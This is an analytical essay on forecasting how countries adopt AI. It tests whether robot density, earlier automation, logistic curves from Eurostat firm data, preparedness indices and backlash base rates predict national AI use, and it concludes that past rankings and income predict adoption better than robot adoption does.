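A forecast of AI adoption could start from the factors that researchers have linked to the adoption of earlier machines. In the table, "up" means countries with more of a factor tend to use more of the technology, and "down" means they tend to use less. Strong evidence means researchers tried several ways of separating cause from coincidence and mostly got the same answer. Moderate evidence is a careful comparison or several consistent associations, and weak evidence comes mainly from case studies, calculations or mixed results.

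| Factor | Robots | Cash machines | Self-checkout | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and skills | Up, weak | Up, weak | Untested | Up, moderate |
| Wages | Up, moderate | Up, weak | Up, weak | Unclear |
| Ageing | Up, strong | Untested | Up, weak | Unclear |
| Employment protection | Disputed | Untested | Untested | Down for extensive use, moderate |
| Unions | Up, moderate | Mixed, weak | Down, weak | Untested |
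| Regulation | Up, weak | Mixed, moderate | Mixed, moderate | Little effect, weak |
| Norms | Little effect, weak | Up, weak | Unclear | Little effect, weak |

Only one of the 28 cells, the effect of ageing on robot adoption, has strong evidence, and it is unclear whether that effect extends to AI. Income and skills are the factors most likely to predict adoption of any technology, because the direction of each one's effect is the same wherever there is evidence.

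### Do countries with more robots use more AI?

If the causes of robot adoption also drove AI adoption, countries should rank similarly on both. For the seven countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, a small test compares robot density in 2024 with the share of workers using generative AI in early 2026. The robot ranks come from Robotics 24/7's *IFR report* (2026), which places Britain outside the world's top 20. Sweden and the Netherlands tie on AI use, as do Germany and France.

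| Country | Rank on robots | Rank on AI | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 5.5 | 20.25 |
| Sweden | 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| United States | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| France | 6 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Britain | 7 | 2 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 56, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 56) / (7 × 48) = 0. It ranges from −0.14 to 0.11 depending on how the tied pairs are ordered. With seven countries, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

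The sample is too small for this to prove that robot and AI adoption are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.75 to 0.75. Britain, which has few robots but uses a lot of AI, contributes almost half of the total. Without Britain, the correlation would be between 0.14 and 0.54.

A different survey can also change the answer. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) surveyed about 80,000 workers in eight countries. The share who used AI at work more than once a month was 46% in Germany, 43% in the US, 41% in Britain and 39% in France. For these four countries, the correlation with robot density is 0.8, whereas Bick and colleagues' data give 0 or −0.4. But four countries in random order would give a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six. Japan has almost as many robots per employee as Germany, but only 18% of its workers used AI in the Indeed survey. Adding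 Japan lowers the correlation to 0.3.

Surveys disagree even more about levels. In Eurostat's household survey, 15.8% of people in Germany and 18.4% in France used AI for work, according to Euronews (2026). ZEW's *Employees Use AI* puts the figure at more than half of German employees. Part of the difference is that Eurostat counts everyone aged 16 to 74, including people without a job. Ireland came first in the Indeed survey, with 70% of workers using AI, but only 20% of Irish firms used it in 2025, the same as the EU average. A forecaster therefore has to choose the survey before making the forecast. Otherwise, almost any forecast will look correct in at least one survey.

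### Will this year's leaders lead next year?

A simpler rule is to predict, without considering causes, that the countries ahead in AI adoption this year will be ahead next year. This rule is hard to outperform because the order of European countries by firms' AI use has been stable since 2021.

In 2024 Denmark, Sweden and Belgium had the highest shares of firms using AI, and Romania, Poland and Bulgaria the lowest, according to EU Reporter's *Usage of AI technologies increasing in EU enterprises*. The same three countries were at the bottom in 2025, in the same order. Denmark was still first, but Finland had moved up to second, with Sweden third at 35% and Belgium fourth, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The rule failed more clearly in 2024, when the share of Swedish firms using AI rose by 14.7 points from about 10%.

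Two countries have since published figures for 2026. The share of firms using AI reached 55% in Finland, up 17 points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Germany it reached 37%, up 11 points. Finland's lead over Germany grew from about 12 points to 18.

The rule looks slightly better than it is, because rich and poor countries rarely swap places in the ranking, and most of the disagreement about causes concerns the order among rich countries. The rule also needs an existing ranking, which AI agents do not have yet, so a forecaster would have to use the ranking for AI in general or forecast from the causes of adoption.

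### Extending the European curve

Forecasting the level of use, and not just the order of countries, requires an assumption about growth, such as a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. On this curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. In the EU, 13.5% of firms used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025, so the ratio rose from 0.156 to 0.25, a factor of 1.6. If it grew by the same factor again, it would reach 0.40 in 2026, and about 29% of firms would use AI.

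When Eurostat publishes the actual figure, it will reveal little about the ceiling, as the table shows.

| Ceiling (%) | Forecast for 2026 (%) | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26.5 | 35 | 39 |
| 60 | 27.8 | 43 | 53 |
| 80 | 28.3 | 48 | 64 |
| 100 | 28.6 | 51 | 73 |

The four forecasts differ by only two percentage points for 2026 but by 34 for 2030. A straight line through the last two years of data gives the same 26.5% for 2026 as the logistic curve, so a result of exactly 26.5% would not show that the logistic curve is right.

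Other evidence makes a low ceiling unlikely. Finland has already passed 50%, and 83% of Finnish firms with at least 100 employees use AI. In the European Commission's separate survey of small and mid-sized firms, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*. If they all did, use would reach 63%. But some of those firms may not follow through, and Romania's ceiling may differ from Finland's.

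Eurostat also changed its survey in 2025, adding an eighth technology to the list, AI that generates pictures, video or sound, which became the second most common that year. A firm that used only such tools in both years would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user in 2025. If 2% of firms did this, the comparable figure for 2024 would be 15.5% and the forecast for 2026 would fall to 25%. Bick and colleagues point out that these tools improved greatly between the two surveys, so there may have been few such firms in 2024.

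### Turning the forecast into a range

Past errors show how far off a forecast of this kind can be. A forecast based on the 2023 and 2024 figures would have put the EU at 21.7% in 2025, slightly above the actual 20%. For 2026, applying the EU's growth factor of 1.6 to Germany and Finland gives 36% and 49%, while the actual figures were 37% and 55%.

Dividing each actual ratio of users to non-users by the predicted one gives errors of 0.90 for the EU in 2025, 1.04 for Germany and 1.26 for Finland. Multiplying the EU's forecast ratio of 0.40 by the lowest and highest of these gives a range of 27% to 34% for 2026. Three errors are too few to attach a precise probability to the range. It may be too wide for the EU as a whole, because national errors partly cancel out, and too narrow for a single country.

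It also leaves out the largest recent error. AI use in the EU barely rose between 2021 and 2023, and a curve fitted to those two years would have predicted 8.3% for 2024. The actual figure was 13.5%, because ChatGPT had arrived in the meantime. An error of that size in 2026 would put the EU at 41%. The German and Finnish figures make this unlikely, but a forecast for 2030 should allow for an error of similar size.

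The same method gives forecasts for individual countries. The table uses both the EU's growth factor and each country's own growth from 2024 to 2025.

| Share of firms using AI (%) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, EU growth | 2026, own growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 27.6 | 42.0 | 54 | 58 |
| Sweden | 25.1 | 35.0 | 46 | 46 |
| Bulgaria | 6.5 | 8.5 | 13 | 11 |
| Poland | 5.9 | 8.4 | 13 | 12 |
| Romania | 3.1 | 5.2 | 8 | 9 |

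Finland's 55% falls between the two forecasts for Denmark, so Denmark could lose first place. Bulgaria and Poland are too close to call. A forecast that Denmark will stay far ahead of Romania is safe but uninformative.

### Holding out a technology

To test whether older machines help to predict AI adoption, a forecaster can set aside the AI data, predict how countries rank from their adoption of the older machines, and then compare the prediction with the AI data. Extending a curve does not test this.

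The forecaster first puts adoption of robots, cash machines and self-checkout on a common scale, such as how far each country is above or below average. A regression on these three technologies then gives weights for wages, ageing, employment protection and the other factors. The forecaster fixes the weights, uses them to rank countries on AI adoption, and counts how many pairs of countries are in the right order. Guessing would get half of the pairs right, and a useful model should also beat a ranking by income alone. Repeating the test with each technology left out of the regression in turn shows whether one success was luck.

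Nobody has the data to forecast AI adoption properly from all three technologies, because of the problems with counts of self-checkout and cash machines. The simplest forecast uses only robots. Among the seven surveyed countries, 19 pairs differ clearly in AI use, and the country with more robots also uses more AI in nine of them, which is no better than chance. In one of the other ten pairs, Britain has far more self-checkout machines per person than Germany and also uses more AI, but one pair is too few to show that self-checkout predicts AI use.

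A model based mainly on robots would give ageing a large positive weight. It would therefore rank Japan and Italy high for AI adoption, but both use relatively little AI.

Forecasters can also spoil the test through their choice of factors. Researchers now know that countries where more people use computers at work also use more AI. Adding computer use to the model for that reason would mean using the data the test is supposed to withhold. Forecasting the adoption of AI agents would be a cleaner test, because forecasters can publish the weight they give each factor before any statistical office measures the use of agents.

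#### Holding out countries

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) did a related test in *Global Automation Atlas*, hiding countries instead of technologies. They had a language model judge whether existing technology could take over a worthwhile part of each of 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies. The share of tasks judged to qualify ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

They then predicted firms' AI use in Eurostat's data from measures of national readiness and fixed task scores, which are the same for every country. They tested the model on 23 countries, leaving each one out when fitting it, and adding their own country-specific scores for AI reduced the error in 19 of them. In a World Bank survey of firms' technology, country-specific scores beat fixed scores in 11 of 12 countries and reduced the overall error by 12.6%.

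The results suggest that a model fitted to AI use in some countries can predict it in others. Predicting AI use from robots or cash machines is harder, because the relationship may change from one technology to another. The language model's training data may also have included information about which countries use a lot of AI. If so, its scores would already partly reflect the AI use being predicted.

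### Preparedness indices

Several organisations publish indices of how ready countries are for AI. The best known is the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, introduced in 2024. It scores 174 economies from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The IMF designed it to show how well countries could use AI and manage its effects, not to predict adoption.

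The forecast still does fairly well. Among the seven surveyed countries, it ranks the US and the Netherlands highest and Italy lowest. Its rank correlation with workers' AI use is between about 0.6 and 0.75, depending on how ties are ranked, which is much better than robot density but still below 0.79. Its largest error is for Britain, which uses more AI than its score suggests.

Outside Europe, the index gives Japan and South Korea almost the same score, yet South Koreans use AI far more. Both countries have good networks, educated workers and capable governments, but the index doesn't measure whether offices have stopped using paper or whether employers encourage their staff to try AI.

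The readiness measures in Garg and colleagues' test were also incomplete, since adding information about particular tasks improved most of the predictions. Any index may succeed partly because it reflects income. Bick and colleagues find that richer European countries use more AI, as they did with computers and the internet, and rich countries also score well on infrastructure and education. Income can mislead too, and Bick and colleagues left Ireland and Luxembourg out of that comparison because their GDP per person is so far above other countries'. Forecasters should therefore check whether an index's scores from before AI spread predict adoption better than income alone.

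### Forecasting backlash separately

There are too few comparable events for a regression to predict backlash. A strike at Hyundai, a works council case in Hamburg and a self-checkout law in Rhode Island have different causes and different effects. Reporters also cover disputes and not the many workplaces where nobody objected.

A forecaster can instead define one kind of event and count how often it has occurred. Between 2019 and 2026, for example, American campaigners made at least six attempts to pass state-wide limits on self-checkout, in Oregon, California (twice), Connecticut, Washington and Rhode Island. Only Rhode Island's has succeeded. The success rate is therefore 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to 64%. Even this interval assumes that the attempts were independent, although campaigners in one state learn from those in another.

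The forecaster then has to narrow the estimate using details of the particular case, such as whether the workers who stand to lose share a strong union or a professional licence.

Forecasters need to estimate the size of the effect separately, and averaging can hide it. Suppose half of the employers in an industry would normally install an AI agent, but a law with a 20% chance of passing would reduce that share to 30%. The average forecast is 46%, which describes neither outcome. Reporting both outcomes with their probabilities is more useful.

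### Does AI break the pattern?

Some people would reject forecasting AI adoption from the adoption of earlier machines, because AI is much cheaper and is improving so quickly. An industrial robot costs at least $50,000. A ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month in the US and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version is free. A worker can start within minutes, without installing anything or getting approval from a bank, a ministry or a head office. Data also go out of date quickly, as the European figures from before ChatGPT did.

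Improvements in AI might also remove the obstacles that slowed some countries' adoption of earlier technologies. A small Romanian firm without a software department could ask an AI agent to connect its systems. Someone with poor English or little training could describe a problem to it in everyday Romanian. If a lack of skills causes the gap in adoption between countries, AI that supplies those skills should close it.

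AI costs about the same in all the countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed, yet its use differs widely between them, so low prices do not explain the gaps. Firms seem to have other concerns. When Eurostat asked them about barriers, 70.3% cited a lack of skills, followed by legal uncertainty and data protection, according to Gruppo TIM. A subscription is cheap, but reorganising an office around it takes managers' time and may require new computer systems. Price still matters a little, since a €20 subscription is a much larger share of a Romanian wage than of a Danish one.

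ChatGPT's release also tested whether a sudden improvement in AI changes how countries rank in using it. Use rose sharply, but the ranking barely changed. All countries got the new models at nearly the same time, so better models raised use in most places without giving the trailing countries an advantage.

AI may spread faster than older technologies did, even if countries adopt it in the same order. If Romanian firms keep up their 2023 to 2025 pace, they will reach Denmark's 2025 level of AI use in about four years, whereas Spain lagged the US by 13 years in personal computers. A forecast based on lags from older technologies would therefore underestimate how fast AI spreads.

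If AI is removing the need for skills and good management, the ratio of users to non-users should grow faster in trailing countries than in leading ones. This has not happened so far. Denmark's ratio rose from 12 times Romania's in 2023 to 13 times in 2025. Agents that install and run themselves could still change this, and annual surveys would show the change within a year or two.
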